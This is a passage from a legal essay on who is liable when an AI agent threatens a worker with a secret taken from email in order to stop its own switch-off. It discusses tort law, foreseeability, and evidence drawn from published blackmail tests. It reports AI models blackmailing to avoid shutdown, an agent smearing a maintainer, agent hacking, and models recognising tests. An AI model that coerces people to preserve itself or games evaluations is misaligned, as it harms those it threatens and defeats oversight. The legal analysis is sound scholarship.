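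The tort requires a threat to do something unlawful, an intention to coerce, and a loss caused by the threatened person giving in. Revealing the employee's secret would probably be unlawful in England, where misuse of private information is a tort. But the employee resigned, which the agent had not demanded, so the claim might fail even against a human blackmailer. England's nearest equivalent to intentional infliction of emotional distress is no easier to prove. Since *Rhodes v OPO* (2015), it has required an intention to cause physical harm or severe distress, and recklessness is not enough.

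The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 is more promising because a defendant can be liable if it ought to have known that its conduct amounted to harassment. Courts can award damages for anxiety and financial loss. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), British Gas had spent months sending a former customer bills for money she did not owe and letters threatening to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. The company argued that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument because real people were responsible for what went into the computer, and it let her claim proceed.

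The employee would cite *Ferguson* against any company that blamed its software. But Ferguson had complained repeatedly, so British Gas had good reason to know what its system was doing. The Act also requires a course of conduct, which for a single victim means at least two occasions. An employee who received a single threat has no claim, but an employee who complained to the small firm and then received another threat might.

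### What negligence leaves out

Negligence does not require intent, but it covers fewer losses. Apart from cases of physical danger, section 47 of the Restatement allows recovery for purely emotional harm only if the carelessness occurred in certain activities or relationships where it is especially likely to cause serious distress. The traditional examples are telegraph companies that wrongly announced a death and undertakers who mishandled a body.

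The employee could argue that an agent that writes to people all day resembles the telegraph company, because a frightening message is an obvious risk. This argument is decent against the deployer, which sells a messaging service, but weaker against the developer of a general-purpose model. A judge might also reply that everyone knows a telegram about a death will distress its reader, while most office email is about orders.

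Courts restrict claims for distress because distress is easy to allege and hard to check, and because one careless act can upset many people. Both reasons are weaker here, because the agent's logs contain the threat and the agent chose one person to send it to. American courts may soon say more about distress. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT contributed to wrongful death, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance".

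Lost income alone is no easier to recover. A gas leak that began near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of families from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's supreme court held that the businesses could not recover this income in negligence, because they had suffered no injury to people or property and the court saw no workable way to limit liability. The employee's $60,000 is the same kind of loss unless the illness caused it. If it is, the employee would have to persuade a court to make an exception, on the ground that a single victim doesn't raise the same worry about endless claims.

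Neither the EU's product liability directive nor the proposed AI LEAD Act in the US requires intent. If the employee had no diagnosed illness, the directive would not cover distress or lost pay, but the Act would cover both.

### Ayres and Balkin's objective standards

Ayres and Balkin call AI programs "risky agents without intentions" and think courts should stop looking for actual intentions in them. They propose that courts either presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or ask whether the people who designed, maintained or used it acted reasonably, whatever anyone intended. Contract law similarly holds people to what their words reasonably conveyed.

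Ayres and Balkin base their main argument on why the law requires proof of a guilty state of mind. One reason is to protect freedom, because people who could be liable for innocent mistakes would say less. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court set aside a man's stalking conviction because the jury could convict him without finding that he was at all aware his messages were threatening. The court required at least recklessness. A program has no political liberty and cannot be frightened into silence, so they see no reason to extend this protection to it. They add that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human with an AI agent.

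The two methods could give the employee very different results. If a court presumed that the agent intended to frighten the employee and held the small firm responsible, as it would for a clerk's threat, the firm could owe the full $150,000 even if it had been careful. If the court asked only whether the companies had behaved reasonably, a careful company would owe nothing.

Ayres and Balkin seem to prefer the reasonableness test for wrongs that would require a human defendant to have acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely. For defamation, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product, not to a reckless journalist. Each company in the chain would have duties that depend on its role, such as choosing training material carefully, testing the model and filtering what it writes. They do not explain whether a victim who proved unreasonable conduct could recover for pure distress,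 as in an intentional tort, or whether the limits of negligence would still apply. Their proposal would help the employee much less if those limits applied.

Gervais and Nay disagree with the view that AI cannot have intentions because it has no mind, citing Ayres and Balkin as an example of it. They reply that legal intent has never depended on looking inside a mind. The dispute matters less than it sounds, because Ayres and Balkin would also ascribe intentions to AI where necessary.

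A more serious objection is that the threat of liability can silence the company liable for a program's output, even though it cannot frighten the program. If a harsh message might count as an intentional wrong, a developer has reason to make its model refuse to write legitimate warnings too, such as a letter telling a debtor that the sender will sue. Presuming intent does not reduce this problem, but the reasonableness test does, because under that test a company with a sensible filter is not liable.

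LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that judges and jurors may struggle to decide whether a human who did the same things as an AI agent would have broken the law, because agents can do things that humans would find very hard. Blackmail by email is an easy case, but pressure from a thousand coordinated accounts might not be. The article instead favours giving AI systems legal duties of their own. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) similarly calls for companies to design agents that obey human laws. Such an agent should refuse to blackmail anyone, but if the design failed, the victim would still need a person or company to sue.

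### Weil's warning and the Hawley–Murphy bill

Weil warned, according to Stanciuc, that current law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. This is largely right about crimes and torts that require intent, but too broad for liability in general, because a careless company can still owe the employee damages for the illness.

The gap could grow if agents used human intermediaries. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers an agent that is given lawful instructions but commits a crime by hiring workers through an online labour platform. Such an agent could pay a courier to deliver a blackmail letter. The user would not have asked for a crime, the courier would not know about it, and software cannot have criminal intent. Krook would make users strictly liable for commonly known risks, and developers for public harm and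 systemic risks.

Most of the political argument concerns hacking. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove intentional access without permission. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the law professor Paul Ohm told senators that accounts of OpenAI's incidents would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But Leonard Bailey, who once headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not look to that law as it now stands. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, thought that after several incidents companies could no longer claim ignorance. However, a company can know that its agents sometimes hack without knowing that one is about to attack a particular victim, so that knowledge is better evidence of recklessness than of intent.

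The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also looked for a human behind the AI's actions in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI browser can shop for its users. The court rejected an injunction that Amazon had won. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains that, on the court's reading, the person does the "accessing", not the tool. Users had told that agent to shop. If nobody asked for what an agent did, the same reasoning leaves no obvious person to hold responsible.

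At the start of October 2026, Senators Hawley and Murphy put forward the AI Agent Accountability Act to fill this gap. According to Roll Call, Hawley had said it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a fuller account in Chinese, describes the tests differently. An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. The developer's test is close to ordinary negligence, which is unusual for a crime.

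The bill covers only hacking. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, also describes it as imposing liability "for hacking incidents". The office assistant had permission to read the mailbox and did not break into any system, so the bill would not help the employee.

An agent that broke into the employee's private account and threatened to publish what it found would come closer to being covered by the hacking law. One of the law's existing provisions covers extortion by threatening to reveal information obtained from a computer without authorisation, but it requires an intent to extort money or something else of value. The bill might relax that requirement, depending on its final wording.

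### Speech defences

A defendant may also argue that the First Amendment bars liability because the threat was speech. A human blackmailer would lose this argument. In *Flatley v. Mauro* (2006), a lawyer wrote to the dancer Michael Flatley, demanding a large payment and threatening to publicise a rape accusation against him. The Supreme Court of California held that the letter was extortion, which the Constitution does not protect.

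A company could argue that extortion requires intent, so a threat nobody intended isn't extortion and is protected as ordinary speech. But it is unclear whose speech the court would be protecting. The judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at that stage. People also have a right to receive speech, but the employee did not want this message. Ayres and Balkin argue, moreover, that listeners' rights normally give speech no more protection than speakers' rights do.

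The defence is stronger for a public attack. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a dead soldier's father could not recover for emotional distress from protesters who picketed near the funeral, because their signs mostly addressed public issues. In part of the post about Shambaugh, the agent complained about how open-source projects treat AI contributors, which a court could also consider a public issue. The details the agent invented would get less protection.

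Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service, or its user, as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. This is why people normally can't sue a social network over a stranger's post. A company loses this protection for content it helped create. Gervais and Nay point out that the immunity assumes a platform separate from the speaker, an assumption that generative AI calls into question. The office assistant composed the threat itself, using a secret it took from somebody's email.

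Each of the three companies could claim that "another" had supplied the message. The deployer could point to the developer, whose model chose the words, and the developer could point to the small firm, whose instructions and email prompted them. If all these arguments succeeded, the threat would have no author. A court is more likely to find that a company that shaped the agent's behaviour was partly responsible for what the agent wrote. The small firm did least to shape it, but Section 230 probably would not stop a claim that the firm carelessly opened its mailboxes, because that claim does not treat the firm as a publisher.

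Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal tried to settle the matter in 2023 with a bill to deny generative AI companies this immunity (Engadget, *Senate bill would hold AI companies liable for harmful content*), but Congress did not pass it. The AI LEAD Act, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, includes a finding that its product rules operate "without implicating expressive speech". A finding cannot settle a constitutional question, but this one fits the employee's best argument, that the defect is the agent's tendency to coerce people and not the words it chose.

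### Which claims cover which losses

The table assumes that the employee proves everything else, including causation, and that the defendant can pay. Workers' compensation is available only from the small firm's insurer.

| Claim | Intent or fault required | Lost pay ($60,000) | Treatment ($15,000) | Distress ($75,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil extortion, assault or defamation (US) | Varies | No | No | No |
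| Intentional infliction of emotional distress (US) | Intent or recklessness | Probably, if the threat caused the resignation | Yes | Yes, if severe |
| Negligence (US), if the illness counts as bodily harm | Carelessness | Only pay lost through the illness | Yes | Yes, in many states |
| Negligence (US), if it does not | Carelessness | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Workers' compensation (US) | None | Part of the pay lost through the illness | Yes, though some states exclude illness from shock alone | Generally no |
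| Intimidation (England) | Intent to coerce | Only if it results from giving in | Only if it results from giving in | Only if it results from giving in |
| Harassment (England), after a second threat | Defendant knew or ought to have known | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU product liability directive, with a diagnosed illness | None, but the product must be defective | Only pay lost through the illness | Yes | If national law allows |
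| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Carelessness, a broken promise or an unreasonably dangerous product | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (proposed) | Knowledge or carelessness about hacking | No | No | No |

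## Whether published tests make coercion foreseeable in law

To win any of those claims that depends on carelessness, the employee must show that a reasonable company would have expected an agent to behave like this. The employee's lawyer would show the jury test results, public since the summer of 2025, in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The companies' lawyers would answer that a test staged in a fictional office doesn't predict what will happen in a real one.

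People who say that the tests make coercion foreseeable may mean that the tests raise the legal standard, so that companies owe more care than the ordinary rules require. They may instead mean that the standard stays the same and the tests change the facts to which courts apply it, a claim that is much easier to defend.

### The standard and the facts

In negligence, a company must take the care that a reasonable company would have taken with the knowledge available at the time. Only courts and legislatures can change this rule, but an experiment can affect how it applies by changing what a reasonable company knows.

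Whether a harm was foreseeable can depend on when the risk was published, as in the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954). A spinal anaesthetic paralysed two men during minor operations in 1947. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The profession did not know this could happen until a textbook described it in 1951. The Court of Appeal ruled for the hospital, and Lord Justice Denning said that judges must not look at a 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles". He added that a hospital would be negligent if it did the same thing after the textbook's warning.

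For AI agents, the equivalent of the textbook is two documents that Anthropic published in May and June 2025. Under the same rule, an employee whom an agent threatens today has a much better case than one threatened in 2023, who would have struggled to prove that anybody should have expected it. *Position*, by Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, makes the related argument that existing technical research can already identify categories of "foreseeable harms" and reasonable steps for developers to take.

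Some scholars want to change the standard. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, proposes that judges who still use foreseeability to decide duty should look at broad categories of harm. They would need to find only that agents may foreseeably injure people through misalignment, malfunction or misuse. Juries would still examine the particular facts when deciding breach and the scope of liability. Abungu argues that developers choose performance over predictability when they build these systems, so they should not escape liability by pointing to the resulting unpredictability.

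The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would help with the employee's illness but not the lost pay. It is also less necessary for blackmail, because the published tests have made that a predicted behaviour. It would matter more for conduct that nobody had thought to test for, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's false tip to the police.

Official standards could eventually have a stronger effect than any single study. Krook expects that a future standard from NIST, the US agency for technical standards, might become accepted industry practice. If that standard required a blackmail test before release, a developer that skipped the test would struggle to persuade a jury that it had been careful.

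### How broadly to describe the threat

Whether a threat was foreseeable depends a good deal on how the lawyers describe it.

| Description of the event | Could a developer have foreseen it in July 2025? |
|---|---|
| The office assistant threatened this employee with this secret to stop Friday's switch-off | No |
| An agent with access to email blackmailed somebody to avoid a shutdown | Yes, from the published tests |
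| An agent threatened or smeared a person who obstructed its task | Probably, by a short step from the tests |
| An AI system caused harm | Yes, but so could anyone else |

A defendant would always win under the first description and always lose under the last. Two well-known British decisions help in choosing a description, although they do not bind American courts.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys took one of the lamps into the tent and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, severely burning one of the boys, who was eight. The Scottish courts ruled against him because nobody could have expected an explosion. The House of Lords ruled in his favour because the workers should have expected a child to burn himself on a lamp, and it did not matter that the burns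 happened in an unexpected way.

*The Wagon Mound* (1961) had the opposite outcome. A ship spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the company operating the ship could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The Privy Council in London, which then heard Australian appeals, held that the company did not have to pay for the fire damage, even though anyone could have foreseen that the oil would foul the slipways.

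The employee would rely on *Hughes* to argue that a company that lets software write to anyone unchecked should expect some messages to frighten people, and that blackmail is just an unusual way for that to happen. The deployer would reply that the harm to expect from an order-processing assistant was a wrong delivery date, and that the employee's breakdown is as different from that as a fire is from a stain. This argument was respectable before 2025 but is much weaker now, because the published tests describe the kind of harm that the deployer says it could not have expected.

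A second case about the Sydney fire came out differently because the evidence was different. In 1966 the Privy Council ruled for the owners of two ships at the wharf. Their evidence showed that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire, and that stopping the spill would have cost nothing. The dock company had not wanted to prove that the risk was recognisable in the first case, because its own men had gone on welding above the oil. A deployer that sues its developer for reimbursement would face the same problem, because every published test it cites to show that the developer should have expected blackmail is also evidence that the deployer should have.

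American law gives juries wide freedom to decide how broadly to describe a harm when judging whether it was foreseeable. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, quotes the Restatement as leaving this choice to their "judgment and common sense". Lior wants courts to use broad descriptions for alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those people gave it, because companies know that this problem is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway. Lior argues that if courts required the details to be foreseeable, companies could always say that the particular failure was new, and liability would not deter anyone.

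That reasoning is persuasive for blackmail, but it needs a limit. Lior also argues that catastrophic risks are foreseeable, citing a thought experiment in which an AI system told to make paperclips uses up the whole earth to do it. If a thought experiment is enough, almost anything an AI system does is foreseeable, and the foreseeability requirement excludes almost no claims.

One way to set the limit is to look at the available precautions. An approval screen would help against blackmail, smears and bullying, so a company deciding whether to install one would consider them together. That favours the third description in the table, which would cover Scott Shambaugh's case as well as the employee's, but not a wrong delivery date.

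Some judges may not accept this. According to Abungu, most American courts that consider foreseeability when deciding duty look at the particular injury or risk, and only a handful consistently look at a general category. Even if a court finds a duty, the claim can fail later if the harm came through an unexpected chain of events. The boy in *Hughes* would have lost under that rule.

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* argues that AI makes unusual and even unforeseeable errors, which leave a "foreseeability gap" in tort law. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure rather than on foreseeability. The false police tip fits the description of an unforeseeable error well, but blackmail to avoid a shutdown no longer does, since several developers' models have done it in tests.

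Yao accepts that general foreseeability can help to establish a duty, but replies to Lior that it does not settle how to divide fault. Yao is right. If the developer, the deployer and the small firm could all have foreseen that an agent might threaten somebody, that gives a jury no reason to assign any of them 70% of the fault rather than 20%.

### What each party knew or should have known

A company has actual knowledge of what its people have learned and constructive knowledge of what they would have learned by taking reasonable care. Either is enough for negligence, but punitive damages usually require something closer to actual knowledge.

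Anthropic ran the test, so it has actual knowledge of the results, and its best defence is that it acted on them by retraining its models. Ramakrishnan found that other AI developers facing claims about dangerously misaligned behaviour each said they had taken reasonable precautions, and found none that argued the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

Anthropic's 2025 study reported blackmail by models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Those companies would gain little by proving that nobody there had read it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker sued asbestos manufacturers, and a federal appeals court held them to an expert's knowledge of their products, which meant they had to keep up with published research and run their own tests. Krook likewise thinks the law probably expects more of AI developers than of ordinary users, because developers are experts.

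A reasonable company that read that its model had blackmailed someone in most runs would at least repeat the experiment, even if it doubted the exact rates. The rival could fairly question the rates for models other than Claude, because Anthropic had adjusted the scenario while testing it on Claude models.

A deployer whose business is building products on AI models should read the system card of the model it chooses, though it doesn't need to run a laboratory. The deployer in the example had reason to consider blackmail because it sold an assistant that could read private mail and send messages without approval, which closely matches the conditions of the test. It would have had much less reason if it had used the same model to translate manuals.

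Small firms and hobbyists don't have to follow AI research. A jury would ask what an ordinary business owner or user of such software would have known at the time. News coverage spreads this knowledge further every month, though some groups learn faster than others. A programmer who let an agent work unsupervised on open-source projects in January 2026 could plausibly say that nobody expected it to attack a maintainer, but one who did so a year later would have had the Shambaugh affair as a warning. Either programmer could have expected that an unsupervised agent with a blog might publish something false.

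In the tugboat case, *The T.J. Hooper*, the missing radios mattered because weather reports were already being broadcast. A developer that assigns nobody to read misbehaviour research is in much the same position. Under the same case, a deployer cannot justify lacking an approval screen by saying that no competitor has one, provided that the screen was available and worth its cost. In June 2025, Anthropic recommended human approval for irreversible actions, so a deployer could not say that nobody had thought of it.

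*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) goes further than negligence law. It argues that a developer owes the users of its AI assistants an obligation to know, within reason, about harms that only the developer can detect, and that not knowing is itself a breach. Independent reviewers would check the developer's view of how much monitoring it can afford. The proposal would do little for the employee, because a fiduciary duty protects people who have entrusted their interests to someone, and the employee had entrusted nothing to the developer.

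### Test rates in the Hand formula

The probability in the Hand formula is, for blackmail, the product of the two chances described earlier. A precaution that costs B is therefore due when

B < s × r × L

Here s is the yearly chance that a customer's agent faces the kind of situation staged in the tests, and r is the blackmail rate. A published test can estimate only r.

The loss L is again $150,000. The table shows the most a precaution could cost per customer per year and still be required, if it prevents every threat.

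| Blackmail rate (r) | Situation arises for 1 in 1,000 customers | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96%, the rate for Claude Opus 4 | $144 | $14.40 | $1.44 |
| 7%, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its awareness of being tested suppressed | $10.50 | $1.05 | $0.11 |
| 3%, roughly the highest rate consistent with zero in 100 runs | $4.50 | $0.45 | $0.05 |

An approval screen that costs $4 is required in four of the nine cases. Replacing the worst model with the best divides the figure by 32, but moving from the left column to the right, which changes the assumed frequency, divides it by 100. The unknown frequency can therefore affect the outcome more than the publicized rates do.

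The same problem affects the developer. Its two million customers had 200 episodes a year, which is what a model with a 10% blackmail rate would produce if the situation arose for one customer in 1,000. At that frequency, training that cost $5 million and prevented six episodes in seven was well worth the money. If the situation arose for only one customer in 100,000, there would be two episodes a year, and this risk alone would not have made it careless to skip the training. The training pays for itself if the situation arises for more than about one customer in 5,100.

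The developer may be able to measure this frequency. Suppose a privacy-protecting search of its logs would cost $50,000 and could settle a $5 million decision. A reasonable company would normally run the search, and one that never did could not rely on its own uncertainty. The employee can make the same argument against the deployer if the deployer keeps the logs. The argument fails against the small firm because one customer's mailbox provides almost no information about how often a one-in-5,000 event occurs.

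(Krook notes that scholars disagree about defining negligence this way. Even so, expert witnesses on both sides would probably argue about these two probabilities.)

### Contrived scenarios and low scores

Defendants will say that the tests were contrived, since Anthropic's researchers deliberately closed off the harmless options. That is a good reason to think the test rates overstate how often agents blackmail people, but not a good reason to think nobody could have foreseen the blackmail.

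Car makers also use artificial tests. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a 13-year-old boy was badly burned when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and the Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. Ford had crashed a production Pinto backward into a fixed barrier at 21 miles per hour, and a bolt head had punctured the tank. A California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, relying in part on evidence that Ford's management knew about the crash tests and put off cheap fixes. Ford could not have defended itself by arguing that drivers rarely reverse into walls at that speed.

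The comparison is imperfect because engineers understand how a barrier test relates to a collision on the road, whereas nobody has shown how a blackmail rate in a fictional company relates to conduct in a real one. But the defence weakens the more closely real events resemble the test. The agent in the example found a shutdown plan and a personal secret in the same mailbox, almost exactly as in the test.

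Low coercion scores for newer models help a developer show that it took care and that the remaining risk was small. They also help a person suing over an older or rival model show that a safer one was possible by the time the newer model existed.

A score of zero on a blackmail test may protect the deployer more than the developer. A deployer that reads the score has some reason to think blackmail is no longer a concern, so a jury may excuse it for leaving out the approval screen. But if the developer knew that its model scored zero partly because it recognised the test, and published the score without saying so, the employee could argue that the developer misled the only company able to add a safeguard.

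### Getting the tests before a jury

The hearsay rule keeps many out-of-court statements from the jury, but it does not exclude a company's own statements when they are used against it. The employee could therefore use a developer's system card against that developer. Anthropic's findings about Google's Gemini models could help show that Google had notice of a risk, but to prove how Gemini behaves, the employee would normally need an expert to explain and defend the experiment.

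Broader risk reports raise the same possibility. Axios's *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes an Anthropic sabotage report mainly about actions its models take without malicious human direction. Anthropic considered the risk low but not negligible. A plaintiff would present that assessment to the jury as proof that the company had considered the danger, and the company would present it as proof of diligence. According to the contents list in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a later risk report has a section on unmonitored agents "with access to sensitive resources". That section would be useful evidence in a claim about poor monitoring, but less useful in one about blackmail.

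Anthropic has also published a "risk-benefit determination" in a risk report. This is close to a Hand calculation made before any harm occurred. It could help the defence if the reasoning was careful, but could badly hurt it if the company left out the risk to people like the employee.

Developers already use published tests in their own defence. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in 2025. In its answer, which Ramakrishnan quotes, OpenAI says the model passed thorough testing and cites its public safety scorecard. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) would make such evidence central by having courts treat an AI system's safety architecture as a sign of how much care the people behind it took.

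American courts generally admit an earlier incident only if it was substantially similar to the one in dispute. They are usually less strict if the plaintiff offers it to show that the defendant had notice of a danger. The attack on Shambaugh is fairly similar to the employee's case, because an agent tried to hurt a person who stood in its way. The hacking incidents of July 2026 are less similar. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, recounts that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. A judge could reasonably admit the breach as evidence of weak monitoring but not as evidence that agents threaten people.

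The parties will also argue over model versions. A developer can say that a test of last year's model proves nothing about this year's, especially after retraining. The employee would answer that the developer trained both models using the same methods, and would ask for the newer model's test records.

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make their products safer. If the agent threatened the employee in March and the developer retrained its model in May, the employee could not use the retraining to prove negligence or a defect. The employee could still use it to rebut a claim by the developer that better training was not feasible.

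The rule has gaps that matter for software that changes every few weeks. It does not cover a fix made before the injury, so someone threatened in June by an older copy of the model could use the May retraining as evidence. Many courts also admit evidence of fixes by other companies, and in those courts the employee could cite Anthropic's training results against a rival. Some courts do not apply the rule to a test or investigation done after the injury, because it does not make anything safer by itself. California's version does not apply to strict product liability.

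**Privilege.** A developer might try to keep its red-team results secret by having lawyers commission the tests. Attorney–client privilege protects communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts, so the developer would still have to answer questions about how its model behaved. A separate protection for documents prepared because of expected litigation is unlikely to cover tests that a company runs before every release.

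A dispute over a data breach at the bank Capital One shows how hard it can be to keep an internal investigation confidential. The bank's lawyers had hired a security firm to investigate, and the bank argued that the firm's report was protected from disclosure. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand it over, largely because the bank would have obtained a similar report anyway. Some companies have asked for a wider privilege for honest self-criticism. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply one to routine safety reviews, reasoning that companies have plenty of other reasons to conduct them.

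According to fathomai, an AI policy newsletter, the judge in *Garcia* let the negligence claim proceed partly because of the allegation that the chatbot's developers knew of its inherent risks. The case settled, so nobody had to prove that knowledge with test results.

A New York decision about a human employee may be more useful. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), the state's highest court let investors sue an investment bank for negligent supervision after one of its employees defrauded them. The court emphasised allegations that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behaviour. Ramakrishnan argues that deception in tests similarly makes fraud by AI models "readily foreseeable". The analogy would extend to blackmail, and the case is also attractive to a blackmailed employee because the investors' loss was purely financial. However,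 a judge may want more evidence than a model's conduct in a fictional job, since the bank's employee had misbehaved in a real one.

Lawyers expect foreseeability to be a main issue when courts apply negligence law to AI incidents, according to a New York Times report described in 정 (2026), *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건*. A company that knew of a risk and did not deal with it could be liable, but negligence would be harder to prove if even the developer did not expect the AI's conduct.

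Under Ramakrishnan's approach, plaintiffs could avoid much of this argument. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, a jury could infer from that alone that the developer had been careless. The employee could then reach a jury without expert testimony or test results. The developer would use its test records to rebut the inference.

### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

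Under the European Union's new product liability directive, the employee does not have to prove that the developer should have foreseen the threat. Foreseeability still matters, because the developer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

The directive's preamble refers to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so what the developer itself knew is irrelevant. In a 1997 case about the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice accepted that knowledge counts only if it was accessible. An adviser to the court had given the example that a European manufacturer could not be expected to know the findings of a researcher in Manchuria who publishes only in a local Chinese-language journal. Anthropic published its blackmail results in English on its website, and newspapers around the world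 reported them.

In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), which also concerned the older directive, an English court held that the defence was not available once the risk was known. Blood transfusions had infected patients with hepatitis C at a time when doctors knew of the risk but had no test to find the virus in a particular bag. On that reasoning, the defence has probably been lost for blackmail since June 2025, even if nobody can tell in advance which conversation will produce a threat. It could still work for a kind of coercion that no researcher had yet seen.

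To use this defence, the developer must show that the defect was undiscoverable when it released the product and for as long as the product remained under its control. A model that the developer runs on its own servers stays under its control, so a study published after release can end the defence. A study published by one developer can also end it for all its competitors.

### Whether publication counts as a warning

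A developer that has published bad test results may argue that it warned the public, and that anyone who then connected the model to a mailbox took responsibility for the outcome. This argument is weak against the employee. The employee did not choose the model, and knowing about the tests would not have kept the agent out of the mailbox.

A developer's defense that the danger was already known is stronger against a deployer. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician sued a manufacturer for not warning him that heating a refrigerant could produce a toxic gas. The Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer need not warn professionals of a danger that people in their trade should already know. A developer could make the same argument about businesses that build agents for a living, but not about hobbyists or customers who buy an AI office assistant,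 because they are not in the trade.

A deployer who reads that a model blackmailed a fictional executive learns that there is a danger, but not what to do about it. Anthropic's 2025 advice to require human approval and limit what an agent can read is much closer to a proper warning. A developer that later announces perfect test scores weakens its earlier warning, because a deployer could reasonably conclude that the problem has been solved.

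Even an effective warning would only add a careless deployer to the case, without excusing a developer that could have made the model safer.

### Whether liability discourages testing

Ramakrishnan warns that tort law can give companies a reason not to look for problems. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models. The first finds in testing that its model blackmails people in 40% of runs, and releases it after a partial fix. The second does no tests. If each model then threatens someone, the first developer's records help the victim prove that the developer knew of the risk, which may bring punitive damages. The second developer's victim has no such records and must prove what a test would have revealed.

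This is a serious problem because society depends on developers to discover what their models do. According to Ramakrishnan, strict liability would not solve it. Proof that a company knew of a danger would still increase punitive damages and awards for suffering, and test results could still help a victim show that the model caused the harm.

But not testing is risky too. *Borel* required manufacturers to test, and a jury would probably think badly of a company that avoided learning whether its product blackmails people. The second developer would also have no safety scorecard to show the court, as OpenAI has in the Raine case. Large customers may refuse to buy a model without test results. Companies probably have more reason to avoid publishing than to avoid testing, since they need the results to improve their models but don't need to publish them.

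Disclosure laws can partly correct this. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Ramakrishnan quotes the law's definition of that risk, which includes a model acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human did it. A plaintiff could point out that a legislature had anticipated extortion by AI.

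However, the definition applies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer could comply with SB 53 without disclosing a test in which its model blackmailed one executive. Extending the law to coercion of individuals would give developers less choice about publishing such tests, so honest developers would no longer be the only ones creating evidence against themselves.

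Legislators could also limit how plaintiffs use the results. US federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits, but victims can still prove the facts in other ways. A similar rule for AI tests that developers submit to a public body might encourage more developers to test thoroughly. The employee would lose the simplest proof that the developer knew of the risk, but could ask an expert to rerun the blackmail test if the developer had to keep the old model available.

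## Whether the agent's own choice breaks the chain of responsibility

Even a company that should have expected an agent to threaten people can argue that the agent, not the company, caused the harm. The developer in the running example could argue that it sold a model that can write almost any kind of message, and that the small firm asked only that customer orders keep moving. The agent picked a threat from the thousands of things it could have written, including a polite objection, and no human ordered, suggested or saw it. The developer could conclude that a company that supplies a capable assistant does not cause whatever the assistant decides to do, just as a school that teaches someone to write does not cause the blackmail letter they send years later.

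The deployer and the small firm could make much the same argument. If it succeeded for all three, nobody would have caused the employee's loss.

### The law of intervening causes

An intervening cause is an act or event that comes between the defendant's conduct and the harm. If it ends the defendant's liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause.

Older American courts gave great weight to whether a wrongful act was deliberate. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.* (1910), a railway tank car derailed and spilled gasoline in Louisville, and a man struck a match that set off an explosion. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had meant to cause the explosion, because the railway had to expect carelessness but not arson. By that reasoning, the companies would have a stronger defense because the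 office assistant's threat was deliberate.

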